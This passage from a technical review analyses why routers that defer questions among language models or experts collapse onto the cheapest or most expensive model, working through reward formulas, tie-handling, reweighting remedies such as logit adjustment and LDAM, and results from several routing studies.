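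| Only the middle one | 23.0% | 41.9% | 35.1% | 7.4 |
| None | 28.7% | 33.0% | 38.3% | 9.4 |

When only the largest model is right, the costs for the largest, middle and smallest models are 1.0, 1.6 and 1.1, so their rewards are 2.7, 2.1 and 2.6. The largest model's share of the total reward is then only 1.4 percentage points above the smallest's, a lead of 0.04 in log-odds. When all three are right, the largest model's log-odds against the smallest are $-0.83$, so a router that can distinguish the two kinds of question almost perfectly can still send both to the smallest model.

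A different reward formula also produces a near-tie. Dividing every cost by 2 and using one minus the result as the reward gives targets of 43.5, 17.4 and 39.1 percent when only the largest model is right. Its lead over the smallest grows to 4.3 points, which is still small because their costs differ by only 0.1.

Uncertainty about the question pushes the router further towards the smallest model. The largest model's price is 0.9 higher than the smallest's, so if the router can't tell the questions apart, the loss from sending the largest model one question that both or neither can answer cancels the gain from sending it nine that only it can answer. This follows from the correct decision rule, so much of the pull towards the smallest model is not a training failure.

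The second reward version also gives each example a total weight proportional to the sum of the experts' costs. Questions that no model can answer have a total reward of 9.4, nearly three times that of questions that every model can answer, although routing can only save money on them. With one minus the rescaled cost, the order reverses and the questions that every model can answer weigh most. These weights make no difference to a router that can fit each question separately, but a small router shares its parameters across questions, so heavily weighted questions influence how it routes the others.

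The prices also limit how much a collapsed router can lose. Using the smallest model adds 0.1 to the cost when only the largest model is right, and 0.5 when the middle model is the best choice. Cortes and colleagues report that these cases make up 31.2 and 12.0 percent of the questions, so a perfect router could improve on always using the smallest model by at most $0.312\times0.1+0.120\times0.5\approx0.091$. About two-thirds of that comes from the middle model. They also report a gap of 0.115 between their own method and a TDEF router that always chose the smallest model. That is more than a perfect router could gain on the same questions, so the two averages must reflect different test questions or a cost that the stated prices leave out.

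### How far the comparison with rare classes goes

The reward formulas and fitted targets follow from the loss and hold for any amount of data. Training failures come from finite samples, penalties, short training and limited models, and the targets determine how small a shortfall is enough to cause one. The formulas and targets do not cause failures by themselves, because the loss is consistent whether coverage is 90/10 or 50/50.

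Cortes and colleagues explain the failure differently, by analogy with long-tailed classification, a form of label imbalance in which classifiers sometimes do hardly better than always predicting the most common class. They infer that deferral algorithms overfit to the dominant expert in the same way. They acknowledge that researchers have not studied the problem much in two-stage deferral. They offer the analogy as motivation and support it with experiments, but they do not derive collapse from the TDEF loss.

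The analogy with long-tailed classification holds for sample size, since a router with few examples of a specialist's successes has little to learn from. It is weaker in two other respects. First, researchers usually test long-tailed classifiers on equal numbers of examples from every class, so neglecting a rare class always lowers the score. The deferral loss weights inputs by how often they occur, and the best policy can be to neglect a rare specialist. Second, a specialist with little expert coverage may still be right often, on inputs that a rival handles just as well. It then receives plenty of reward in training but lacks examples where it beats the rival.

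One of their image experiments shows that TDEF can miss exceptions that are easy to see. They trained one expert on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and another on the remaining class, giving each only 1 percent of the other's data. The second expert should have received about a tenth of the images, but the TDEF router sent it 2.1 percent. The router could have identified the class from the image, so this was a training failure.

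The optimiser settings or the strength of the penalty are more likely to explain this than rarity alone. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up a tenth of the images, and ordinary networks routinely learn to recognise all ten at that frequency. On nearly every image, one expert is right and the other wrong, so the targets also clearly favour one of them. Varying the optimiser settings and the penalty strength one at a time, while keeping the 90/10 split, would help to identify the cause.

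## Collapse observed in routers for language models

Cortes and colleagues saw collapse in their Qwen routers, and studies from 2026 with different models, data and training losses found it too. In these other studies, some routers collapsed onto the most expensive model and others onto the cheapest, depending largely on how the training or the decision rule treated questions that several models answer equally well.

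### Routers that settle on the most expensive model

In *When Routing Collapses*, Lai and Ye (2026) examined routers that predict a quality score for each model. Each question has a budget, and the router picks the model with the highest predicted score among those it expects to fit. Among these models, price matters only when predicted scores are exactly equal. They tested eight existing routers on RouterBench, a collection of text tasks with recorded answers from 11 models, and on MMR-Bench, which covers documents, photographs and diagrams.

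On RouterBench, the share of questions deferred to GPT-4 approached 100 percent as the budget grew. An oracle that knew the outcomes and chose the cheapest of the best answers used GPT-4 for fewer than 20 percent of the questions. On MMR-Bench, two routers almost always called the strongest model, and two others sent over 80 percent of the questions to the two strongest, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

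Lai and Ye tested three representative routers on the questions used to train them. The routers still concentrated on the strongest model, so the problem doesn't depend on unfamiliar inputs. Giving them the true prices instead of predicted ones also changed little, so errors in predicting prices explain little of it.

The paper's own explanation starts from ties. Most RouterBench answers are simply right or wrong, and when the budget allows every model, at least two models tie for best on 94.9 percent of the questions. The argument then runs as follows:

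1. A cheap and an expensive model both answer a question correctly. The oracle sees a tie and picks the cheap one.
2. The router sees only the question and predicts, say, 0.800 for the cheap model and 0.801 for the expensive one.
3. The scores are not exactly equal, so price plays no part, and a difference of 0.001 sends the question to the expensive model.
4. A larger budget makes the expensive model affordable for more questions, so this happens more often.

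To test this, Lai and Ye added random noise to the oracle's scores and reported that its choices moved towards the strongest model.

Noise explains why the tie-break fails, but not why the router picks the expensive model nearly every time. If the noise is independent and equally large for every model, two tied models are equally likely to get the higher score. The router would then pick GPT-4 for at most half of the tied questions and all of the remaining 5.1 percent, or about 53 percent in total. A revised version of the paper attributes the preference for the expensive model mainly to lasting differences between the scores that routers give to different models.

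Those differences can be real. Suppose GPT-4 is right on 92 percent of one kind of question and a small model on 90 percent. If the router's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, it picks GPT-4 about 61 percent of the time. This rises to 92 percent with a standard deviation of 0.01 and 99.8 percent with 0.005. Better prediction makes the concentration worse because the decision rule gives no credit for spending less than the budget. A router that minimised error plus price would choose GPT-4 only if the two extra percentage points of accuracy were worth the price difference.

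When the accuracy target is high, weak information about the questions also pushes routers towards the strongest model. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a cheap model is right 90 percent of the time, a frontier model is right 99 percent of the time, and the router cannot distinguish between questions. Even if the router's predicted probabilities are perfectly accurate on average, it must send 88.9 percent of the questions to the frontier model to reach 98 percent accuracy, and all of them to match the frontier model's accuracy.

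### A remedy that ranks the models

Lai and Ye propose EquiRouter, which learns to put the models in order for each question instead of predicting their scores separately. Model $i$ should rank above model $j$ if it answers better, or if the two answer equally well and $i$ is cheaper. For every such pair, the loss is

$$\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i(x)-s_j(x))}\big),$$

where $s_i(x)$ is the score that EquiRouter gives model $i$. Ties now pull the router towards the cheaper model. EquiRouter also combines the question with a learned description of each model, so that the same question can produce different features for different models.

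The main measure, for which lower is better, is the cost of matching the strongest model's accuracy, as a fraction of the cost of always calling that model.

| Test | EquiRouter | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| RouterBench, first version of the paper | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| MMR-Bench, first version | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| RouterBench, unfamiliar tasks, first version | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| RouterBench, 60% of data for training, revised version | 0.92 | 0.89 |
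| RouterBench, 80% of data for training, revised version | 0.879 | 0.881 |

An ablation in the first version gives the clearest evidence that the loss itself matters. When Lai and Ye replaced the ranking loss with squared error and kept the rest of EquiRouter, the relative cost on RouterBench rose from 0.77 to 0.96, while the best accuracy stayed at about 80 percent. The revised version reports an average relative cost of 0.90 over five random seeds, which reduces the saving over always using the strongest model from 23 percent to about 10 percent. The last two rows of the table also show competing methods matching or outperforming EquiRouter when they have more training data.

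Lai and Ye also introduce a Routing Collapse Index. Each question gets a score of 1 if the router missed the best available answer. Otherwise, its score is the share of models cheaper than the chosen one that would have done as well. On RouterBench, EquiRouter averaged 0.69 and the other routers averaged 0.76 to 0.79. Like the oracle's shares, the index is calculated with hindsight, so even the best attainable router may have a high value.

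A more basic weakness is that the ranking loss uses only the order of the prices, not their size. With two models, the expensive one should rank first only when it alone is right. The fitted score difference is the log-odds of this event, so the router chooses the expensive model only if the event's probability exceeds one half. For example, if the firm's generalist, priced at 0.30, is right on 90 percent of a certain type of question, and its specialist, priced at 0.05, is right on 50 percent, the generalist should answer, because the gain of 0.40 is larger than the price difference of 0.25. But if their errors are independent, the generalist alone is right on only 45 percent of these questions, so the router chooses the specialist. With more models, one set of scores has to fit many pairs, so the threshold is no longer exactly one half, but the size of the prices still has no effect.

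The revised paper shows that a tie rule can be too generous. MixInstruct, another benchmark, grades answers on a continuous scale, so Lai and Ye had to choose how close two grades must be to count as a tie. With a tolerance of 0.01, the relative cost fell from 0.973 to 0.947, and the best average grade fell only from 0.750 to 0.749. With a tolerance of 0.05, the best average grade fell to 0.714, and the router could not match the strongest model's 0.748 at any budget.

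In the same experiments, one baseline may have collapsed in the opposite direction. It was trained by cost-weighted classification and reached only 54 percent accuracy on RouterBench, where most rivals reached 80 percent. Its best accuracy equaled its average across budgets, so a bigger budget made no difference. A router that keeps choosing cheap models would produce this pattern.

### Routers that settle on the cheapest model

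Garg and Sagtani's routers collapsed in that opposite direction after training on labels that mostly named the smallest of four models. The four were Gemma 4 models with between 2 and 31 billion parameters. A judge model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2, and each question's label named the smallest model whose answer earned a 2. They trained three routers on 12,000 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset: a logistic regression on simple features such as length and punctuation, a small neural network on the same features, and DistilBERT, a compact language model that takes the full text as input.

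On 3,000 further Alpaca instructions, the three routers predicted the label correctly 79.27, 79.30 and 79.40 percent of the time. Always predicting the smallest model gives 79.3 percent. The two feature-based routers never identified a question labelled with a larger model. DistilBERT identified 3.6 percent of the questions labelled with the 26-billion-parameter model and none of those labelled with the other larger models.

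Garg and Sagtani then gave each label equal total weight in training. The resulting classifier correctly identified 47.1, 13.3, 9.3 and 54.8 percent of the questions for the four models, from smallest to largest. They conclude that the task is learnable, but the evidence is thin, because the four figures average 31 percent and random guessing would give 25. They also report a final training loss of 1.484, slightly worse than the 1.386 from giving all four models equal probability. The simple features seem to contain very little information about which model a question needs, though these results don't show what a router could learn from the full text.

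### How labels create a majority class

On Alpaca, the questions that every model failed appear to have received the smallest model's label, which would explain its 79.3 percent share of the labels. According to the published success rates, the smallest model answered 66.4 percent of the questions adequately, and no model did for another 13.4 percent. Together these make 79.8 percent, almost exactly the smallest model's share. If the questions that every model failed did receive its label, about one in six of its labels comes from a question it failed.

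Ties account for most of the rest. The largest model was adequate on 72.5 percent of the questions, and at least one of the four was adequate on 86.6 percent. At least 52.3 percent of the questions must therefore have had adequate answers from both the smallest and the largest model. If Garg and Sagtani had assigned every tie, and every question that no model answered adequately, to the largest model, it would have received 85.9 percent of the labels. The same answers can therefore produce a large majority of labels for either the smallest or the largest model, depending on how ties and failures are resolved.

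When both models are right or both are wrong, they differ only in price, so naming the cheaper one is still correct if the label should identify the lowest-cost choice. But an ordinary classification loss gives every label the same weight. In the cost-weighted loss of Mozannar and Sontag, a question that both of the firm's models can answer has a third of the weight of one that only the generalist can answer. With plain labels, such ties therefore count three times as much as they should relative to the questions that need the generalist.

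For two models, these labels match EquiRouter's preferences exactly. Both rank the expensive model first only when it alone succeeds, so both lead to the threshold of one half. So the tie rule that reduces overuse of an expensive model in one experiment can cause collapse onto the cheapest model in another.

The pass mark also ignores how much a stronger model would improve quality. Elbakoury and colleagues compare two equally common types of request with the same upgrade cost. A stronger model would raise expected quality from 0.79 to 0.80 on the first type and from 0.81 to 1.00 on the second. A rule that picks the cheapest model with an expected quality of at least 0.80 would upgrade only the first type, gaining 0.01 instead of the 0.19 available on the second.

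Ties can also go to the model that does best on similar questions. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Tie*, argue that choosing one of several correct models as the label more or less arbitrarily teaches a router to trust models that were right by luck. Their method groups similar questions and counts each model's correct answers in each group. A model that fails a question gets a target probability of zero, and a softmax of the counts divides the probability among the rest. As the formula is written, five extra correct answers in a group give a model about 148 times as much weight, so these "soft" labels are still close to single-winner labels. The method ignores prices, so it is poorly suited to saving money. The paper uses "routing collapse" to mean a loss of accuracy on new questions, so its results do not show whether the method changes the share of questions deferred to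 each model.

### The gap to the oracle

Garg and Sagtani compared the collapsed router with a performance ceiling on Alpaca and two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU (general knowledge) and MedQA (medicine).

| Benchmark | Collapsed router | Reported ceiling | Gap in points | What the ceiling measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 78.7% | 86.6% | 7.9 | At least one model adequate |
| MMLU | 54.1% | 82.1% | 28 | Largest model's accuracy |
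| MedQA | 39.2% | 83.3% | 44 | Largest model's accuracy |

The Alpaca ceiling comes from an oracle, but the other two come from always calling the largest model, which an oracle would at least match. The Alpaca gap looks too small, because a router that always picks the smallest model can give adequate answers only 66.4 percent of the time, 20.2 points below the oracle. The reported 78.7 percent is close to the router's accuracy in predicting labels, which counts choosing the smallest model as correct on questions that no model can answer.

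The grading method also affects the gaps. The judge graded the whole response, while exact matching compared only the chosen letter with the correct one. Strict length limits cut off 65 percent of the MMLU responses and 57 percent of the MedQA responses, and the judge often gave unfinished answers a low grade even when the model had identified the right option.

| Largest model's advantage over the smallest | Judge | Exact matching |
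|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15.9 points | 28.9 points |
| MedQA | 50.7 points | 40.4 points |

The judge understated the largest model's advantage by 13 points on MMLU and overstated it by about 10 on MedQA, where it rewarded fluent medical prose that led to the wrong answer choice. Garg and Sagtani put the total distortion at 13 to 17 points once truncation is included. In this experiment, the distortion is better understood as measurement error than as an opportunity cost of collapsed routing, which is how they describe it, because the routers trained only on Alpaca and grading mistakes on MMLU and MedQA did not affect their training labels.

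Exact matching is also flawed because it leaves out responses without a readable answer letter. On MMLU, these made up 12.4 percent of the smallest model's responses and 5.4 percent of the largest model's. Counting them as wrong widens the gap between the two models from 28.9 to about 31 points. The differences remain large either way, and grading artefacts explain only a minority of them.

Most of the loss on MedQA comes from applying a rule from one kind of question to another. On Alpaca, the largest model is adequate only 6.1 percentage points more often than the smallest, so it is correct to send everything to the smallest model instead of the largest when the features are uninformative and the price difference is above 0.061. On medical questions, the gap between these two models is about 40 points. Garg and Sagtani suggest detecting the subject first and sending medical questions to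 the 26-billion-parameter model. That model scored 78.4 percent on MedQA by exact matching, compared with 42.9 percent for the smallest. Its median response time across their latency tests was 2.8 seconds, compared with 10.6 seconds for the largest.

### Commercial routers that use too many models

A different problem with many commercial routers is that they don't beat random choice between models. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 queries from 17 benchmarks. They compared each router with a baseline that ignores the query and chooses at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, with the odds set so that the baseline cost the same as the router. The routers did not beat the baseline in any of the 14 settings.

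| Router and setting | Models used | Accuracy | Difference from random mix at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca (adaptive) | 96 | 71.0% | −10.5 points |
| Azure (balanced) | 13 | 72.8% | −8.4 |
| Not Diamond (cost) | 5 | 72.5% | −8.8 |
| OpenRouter auto (extra high) | 7 | 78.5% | −3.3 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | 6 | 80.9% | −1.0 |
| Nadir (two tiers) | 2 | 81.1% | −1.4 |

The vLLM result is within the margin of error, and vLLM had the advantage of using the study's own training data. Some of the other routers did not yet offer Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had come out less than two weeks before the tests. When Wang and colleagues compared each router with a random mix of the models available to it, five settings were within the margin of error and the others still fell short. RouterBench similarly reported in 2024 that none of its learned routers beat a random mix of cost-efficient models.

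At 10 dollars per thousand queries, the random mix answered 81.2 percent correctly, slightly more than any commercial setting at any price. Gemini costs 96 percent less than Opus in these tests, and the reported costs imply that Gemini gets at least about 95 percent of the queries in the mix, so the mix is itself close to collapse. It still did better than a router that spread its queries over 96 models.

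Wang and colleagues attribute the large rosters to two assumptions that found little support in their data. The first is that models of intermediate strength fill useful gaps in price. Yet even a router given the difficulty of every query, with its models chosen using the test data, lost at most one percentage point when limited to two models. The second is that models specialise. In their 26-model pool, a single measure of ability predicted nearly as well as a statistical model with eight additional dimensions of skill. In SPROUT, an older and more varied pool, however, choosing a model by the source of the query worked better than choosing by difficulty.

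A small roster does not guarantee good results, however. Not Diamond's cost setting used only five models and did worse than Azure's balanced setting, which used 13. Wang and colleagues also built their own router, which sends Opus the queries with high predicted difficulty and Gemini the rest. Its accuracy was within the margin of error of the random mix. Gemini was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus overall, so even good routing between them could add little accuracy.

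### Why the hardest queries stay with cheap models

The commercial routers also showed almost no tendency to send harder queries to stronger models. Wang and colleagues measured this with a correlation that equals 1 when harder queries always go to stronger models, and no setting exceeded 0.18. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in learned routers, whose deferral shares barely changed on questions that few models could answer. Those questions were a minority in every benchmark but accounted for 53.3 to 80.7 percent of the gap to the oracle.

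Sending the hardest queries to a cheap model can still be the right decision. Wang and colleagues use the Rasch model from educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the model's ability minus the query's difficulty. For a strong model with ability 2 and a weak one with ability 0, the chances are as follows.

| Difficulty of the query | Strong model | Weak model | Gain from the strong model |
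|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (easy) | 98% | 88% | 10 points |
| 1 (moderately hard) | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 4 (very hard) | 12% | 2% | 10 points |

At a price difference of 0.25, only the moderately hard query is worth sending to the strong model. Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern using the open model gpt-oss-20b as the weak model and Claude Opus 5 as the strong one. Accuracy was 6.3 points higher when Opus received the queries between the 60th and 80th percentiles of difficulty than when it received the hardest fifth.

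They still recommend rewarding routers for sending the hardest queries to the strongest model, because they say users would want the better model to try. They present this as a design choice. It makes sense if a partly correct answer has some value. But the deferral loss counts every wrong answer equally, so a query that every model will fail should go to the cheapest one.

These results are evidence against treating an even distribution of work as a goal. Ranking allocations by evenness would put Orca's above the nearly collapsed mix that beat it by 10 points. The shares alone also would not distinguish the harmless skew on Alpaca from the harmful one on MedQA.

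### Avoidable loss and skewed shares

Showing that a loss was avoidable requires an alternative that does better without knowing the outcomes in advance. For the commercial routers that did worse than a random mix of their own available models, that mix is such an alternative, although the comparison does not show how much of the loss came from a poor choice of models and how much from poor routing between them. The MedQA loss was also avoidable, since the router only had to recognise a medical question, provided that 40 extra correct answers per hundred are worth the larger model's price. Lai and Ye's ablation shows that changing the loss function could save money at the same accuracy, but much less than the gap between a GPT-4 share near 100 percent and the oracle's 20 percent would suggest.

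The other findings show only uneven shares among the models. Even an accurate router would favor GPT-4 under a loose budget if GPT-4 were slightly better on most questions and unspent budget had no value. The 79.3 percent majority on Alpaca reflects how Garg and Sagtani assigned ties and failures, and none of their routers found queries where departing from the majority choice was useful. Keeping the hardest queries on cheap models is a loss only if a stronger model would have answered enough of them correctly to justify its price.

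## Reweighting and resampling borrowed from class imbalance

When a classifier neglects rare labels, the standard remedies make those labels count for more in training. The same remedies work on a router, with experts in place of labels. In the 90/10 example, exactly one expert is right on each input and prices are equal. Let $\pi_k$ be the coverage of expert $k$, which is 0.9 for the generalist and 0.1 for the specialist, and let $n_k$ be the number of training examples on which expert $k$ is right. If $q(x)$ is the probability that the specialist is right on input $x$, the best router picks the specialist when $q(x)$ is above 0.5.

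### Four ways to favour a rare expert

**Resampling** changes how often the router sees each example. With 1,000 training examples, oversampling repeats each of the specialist's 100 examples nine times, while undersampling throws away 800 of the generalist's 900. The repeats carry no new information about which inputs suit the specialist, and a large network can simply memorise them. If each example won by expert $k$ appears $\omega_k$ times, softmax training fits

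$$s_k^*(x)=\frac{\omega_k\,q_k(x)}{\sum_j \omega_j\,q_j(x)},$$

where $q_k(x)$ is the probability that expert $k$ is the right one.

**Inverse-coverage weights** leave the data alone and multiply each expert's term in the loss:

$$L=-\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{1}{\pi_k}\,w_k(x,y)\,\log s_k(x),$$

where $w_k$ is the expert's reward. When each example has a single right expert, this has the same minimum as oversampling with $\omega_k=1/\pi_k$.

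**Logit adjustment** shifts the scores, which machine-learning researchers call logits. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment*, proposed two versions. One leaves training unchanged and picks the expert with the highest value of

$$f(x,k)-\tau\log\pi_k .$$

The other adds $\tau\log\pi_k$ to each score inside the softmax during training and removes it at inference, so the router must learn a higher raw score for the specialist to offset the term. As *Long-Tail Temporal Action Segmentation with Group-wise Temporal Logit Adjustment* (2024) explains, $\tau$ controls the trade-off between ordinary and balanced error. At $\tau=1$, the specialist's raw score rises by $\ln 9\approx2.20$ relative to the generalist's.

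**LDAM**, short for label-distribution-aware margin, comes from Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*. It subtracts a fixed margin from the right expert's score during training, so that the score has to win by more than it otherwise would:

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{f(x,k)-\Delta_k}}{e^{f(x,k)-\Delta_k}+\sum_{j\neq k}e^{f(x,j)}},\qquad \Delta_k=\frac{C}{n_k^{1/4}} .$$

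In the 90/10 example, the specialist's margin is $9^{1/4}\approx1.73$ times the generalist's. Cao and colleagues also proposed introducing class weights only after an initial stage of training, so that the network can first learn useful features from the unweighted data.

### Moving the threshold from 50 to 10 percent

With inverse-coverage weights, the router selects the specialist when $q(x)/0.1>(1-q(x))/0.9$, or equivalently when $q(x)$ is above 10 percent. Balanced oversampling and logit adjustment with $\tau=1$ give the same threshold, while logit adjustment with $\tau=0.5$ raises it to 25 percent.

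LDAM hardly moves the threshold for a router that can fit any probabilities. The gradients towards the two experts cancel at equal scores when $q\,\sigma(\Delta_s)=(1-q)\,\sigma(\Delta_g)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $s$ and $g$ denote the specialist and the generalist. The resulting threshold stays above 46 percent for every value of $C$. LDAM has its effect when a network can separate the training examples almost perfectly, because the loss then places the boundary further from the specialist's few examples.

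Every input with $q(x)$ between 10 and 50 percent now goes to the wrong expert. Each such decision adds $1-2q(x)$ to the expected loss, or about 0.8 when $q(x)$ is near 10 percent. The overall effect depends on the features. In the table, the flag still marks 80 percent of the specialist's inputs, but its false-alarm rate varies.

| False alarms | Specialist right on flagged inputs | Loss of the best router | Loss with inverse-coverage weights |
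|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| 10% | 47% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 23% | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 15% | 0.10 | 0.47 |

The weights do no harm when the flag is accurate, because no group of inputs falls between the two thresholds. With 30 percent false alarms, they cause 19 extra errors per 100 inputs, nearly tripling the loss. A router with no useful features would place every input exactly on the new threshold, producing a tie between an expert that is right 90 percent of the time and one that is right 10 percent.

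### What the weighted router optimises

These errors follow from a change of objective. The balanced error gives every expert's inputs the same total importance, however few there are:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}P\big(r(x)\neq k \mid k\text{ is the right expert}\big).$$

A weighted router that is wrong on 20 percent of the specialist's inputs and 30 percent of the generalist's has a balanced error of 25 percent. This is half the 50 percent that results from always using the generalist, although the weighted router makes almost three times as many mistakes overall.

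That measure suits a classifier that must recognise rare species as reliably as common ones, but a wrong answer costs the firm the same whether the question is rare or common.

LDAM's quarter power rests on the same choice of objective. Cao and colleagues derive it from a bound in which the error on class $k$ grows with $1/(\Delta_k\sqrt{n_k})$. Minimising the unweighted sum of these terms, with the total margin fixed, gives margins proportional to $n_k^{-1/4}$. If each term instead counts in proportion to its class's frequency, as in the deferral loss, the same calculation gives $n_k^{+1/4}$, and the common expert should have the larger margin. (MILD's margin parameters, which divide score differences instead of being subtracted from a score, also grow with frequency.)

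Shifting the threshold follows directly from the deferral loss in one case, when the mix of inputs in use will differ from the mix in training. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) describes a version of logit adjustment that replaces the training frequencies with the expected ones. Suppose the specialist wins 10 percent of the training examples, but the firm expects 30 percent during tax season. The right threshold on the router's original probabilities is then about 21 percent. This assumes that the specialist's inputs become more common without otherwise changing.

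### When both experts are right

In the earlier example of overlapping experts, the specialist is right on 95 percent of its own inputs and 20 percent of all others, while the generalist is right on 80 percent of the specialist's inputs and 90 percent of the others. The specialist's inputs make up 10 percent of the total and the others 90 percent, which suggests weighting the specialist's terms nine times as heavily.

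On the other inputs, the specialist's weighted reward under TDEF is then $9\times0.20=1.8$, against 0.9 for the generalist, so the router sends everything to the specialist. The remedy has replaced collapse onto the generalist with a far worse collapse onto the specialist. The router's loss is 0.725, whereas always using the generalist would give 0.11 and the best router 0.095.

The weights fail here because they also multiply the reward the specialist earns on questions the generalist can answer too. Oversampling avoids this if it repeats only the examples that the specialist alone gets right. If the experts' errors are independent within each group of inputs, those examples make up 2 percent of the other inputs, while the generalist alone is right on 72 percent. Repeating the specialist's examples nine times therefore doesn't change the decision. Basing the weights on each expert's average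 reward instead of its coverage also works. The factor is then 3.2 instead of 9, and the router again makes the best choice on both groups.

### An early reweighting: Mozannar and Sontag's alpha

The first consistent loss for deferring to an expert already came with an optional weight of this kind. Mozannar and Sontag train a classifier jointly with the option to defer to one expert, whose answer is $m$. If $s_y$ is the softmax value of the correct label and $s_\perp$ that of deferring, their loss is

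$$L^{\alpha}=-\big(\alpha\,\mathbb{1}[m=y]+\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\big)\log s_y(x)-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\log s_\perp(x).$$

When the expert is wrong, the example trains the classifier as usual. When the expert is right, the example trains the model towards both the correct label and deferral, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on the label. A value below 1 shifts the classifier's training towards examples the expert gets wrong and makes deferral more likely. At $\alpha=0$, the setting behind the 6.4-point gain in their simulated trials, the classifier doesn't learn from examples the expert gets right. Because the weight depends on whether the expert is right and not on how rare the expert is, it shifts work between the classifier and the expert but doesn't balance several experts against one another.

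The price is consistency, which holds only at $\alpha=1$. Suppose the classifier's best label is right with probability $a$ and the expert with probability $e$, whichever label is correct. The ideal minimiser of the loss defers when

$$e>a\,\big[1-(1-\alpha)\,e\big].$$

At $\alpha=1$ this is the correct rule, $e>a$. At $\alpha=0.5$, when the classifier is 95 percent likely to be right, the rule still defers to any expert who is right more than 64 percent of the time. Deferring to an expert who is right 70 percent of the time then raises the chance of error from 5 to 30 percent.

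The inconsistent version still did better in Mozannar and Sontag's CIFAR-10 experiments. They simulated an expert who was perfect on the first $k$ classes and guessed on the rest, for $k$ from 1 to 10. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 instead of 1 raised system accuracy by at most 1.3 points for every $k$ up to 9, and the two settings tied at 100 percent when the expert knew every class. They point out that this set-up suits a low $\alpha$. The expert is right either always or a tenth of the time, depending on the class, and neither rate falls in the range where the altered rule misleads a reasonably confident classifier.

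Because $\alpha$ has a sizeable effect on performance, they recommend choosing it on validation data. As a shortcut, they train one model with $\alpha=1$ on most of the data, fine-tune it on the rest for each candidate value, and pick the value and deferral threshold with which the whole system performs best. The threshold shifts the score, much like logit adjustment, but its size is based on validation results rather than a frequency.

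### Extra costs on top of real ones

Cortes and colleagues object to using these methods for deferral. Resampling and class weights train the router on a distribution different from the one it will face, and their benefits are inconsistent and often depend on extensive tuning. Weighting the experts also in effect adds costs to a deferral loss that already includes the real cost of each expert on each input.

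At a threshold of 10 percent, the router uses the generalist only if the generalist is at least 80 percentage points more likely to be right than the specialist. A correct router would do this if the generalist's price were 0.80 higher than the specialist's. The firm's actual price difference is 0.25, so the threshold adds a hidden cost to using the generalist.

Combining the weights with real prices makes the problem worse. Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that only the generalist can answer a question and a 0.3 probability that both models can. The generalist's expected cost is 0.30 and the specialist's is 0.75. Under Mozannar and Sontag's cost-weighted loss, the average pull is 0.525 towards the generalist and 0.075 towards the specialist. Multiplying the specialist's pull by nine raises it to 0.675, so the router sends the question to the specialist, at an expected cost to the firm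 that is 0.45 higher.

### Why a wrong threshold can still help

The objection concerns routers that have learned the probabilities correctly, and collapsed routers often have not. If a router underestimates the specialist, as the TDEF router apparently did in Cortes and colleagues' 90/10 image experiment, a threshold below 50 percent can cancel part of the error.

For example, the penalised router from earlier, trained with the better flag, 100 representative examples and the common default penalty, has log-odds for the specialist of $-0.28$ on flagged inputs and $-2.89$ on the rest. It always picks the generalist, so its loss is 0.10. Adding $\ln9\approx2.20$ raises the log-odds to $+1.92$ and $-0.69$. The flagged inputs now go to the specialist, and the loss falls to 0.065, the best attainable. Sampling noise also becomes less of a risk, because the specialist wins a tenth or less of the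 flagged inputs in very few training sets of 100 examples.

But the same shift makes decisions worse with the weaker flag. The penalised router's log-odds on those flagged inputs are $-0.67$, so adding 2.20 sends them to the specialist when the generalist is the better choice. A shift of 0.5 ($\tau\approx0.23$) would give the best decisions with either flag, but the 90/10 ratio doesn't determine that value, because it depends on how far the penalty has shrunk the router's estimates.

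The same difficulty arises in long-tailed classification. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts* notes that logit adjustment gives unbiased predictions only if the original scores match the true training probabilities. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the model's own bias can differ from the class frequencies, and estimates the correction from the model's predictions. That would not help the penalised router if the estimate were the average prediction, because the router's average probability for the specialist is still exactly 10 percent and the shift would again be $\ln 9$.

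A safer procedure is to include $\tau=0$ among the candidates and choose the value with the lowest deferral loss on held-out data. The objective then stays the same, and the shift only corrects the router's estimates. This requires enough held-out examples from the specialist, since the gap between losses of 0.10 and 0.065 is only three or four errors in 100.

### Balanced weights in a protocol router

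Rare choices can also be expensive, as in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested one language model on 4,181 competition mathematics problems under four protocols: a single direct attempt, repeated self-correction, a team of planner, executor and reviewer, and deliberation among a group of agents. The label for each problem was the successful protocol with the lowest average cost, or "none" if all four failed. The direct attempt received 56.8 percent of the labels and group deliberation 4.2 percent, so balanced weights make a deliberation example count about 13.5 times as much as a direct one.

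The routers were logistic regressions on each problem's text and metadata, such as its difficulty rating. The table gives results on 423 test problems, with cost measured in tokens, the units of text a language model processes.

| Policy | Problems solved | Tokens per problem | Chose a costlier protocol than the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router, unweighted | 61.2% | 41,600 | 12.5% |
| Router, balanced weights | 66.4% | 141,400 | 27.4% |
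| Always self-correct | 78.5% | 47,600 | 63.8% |

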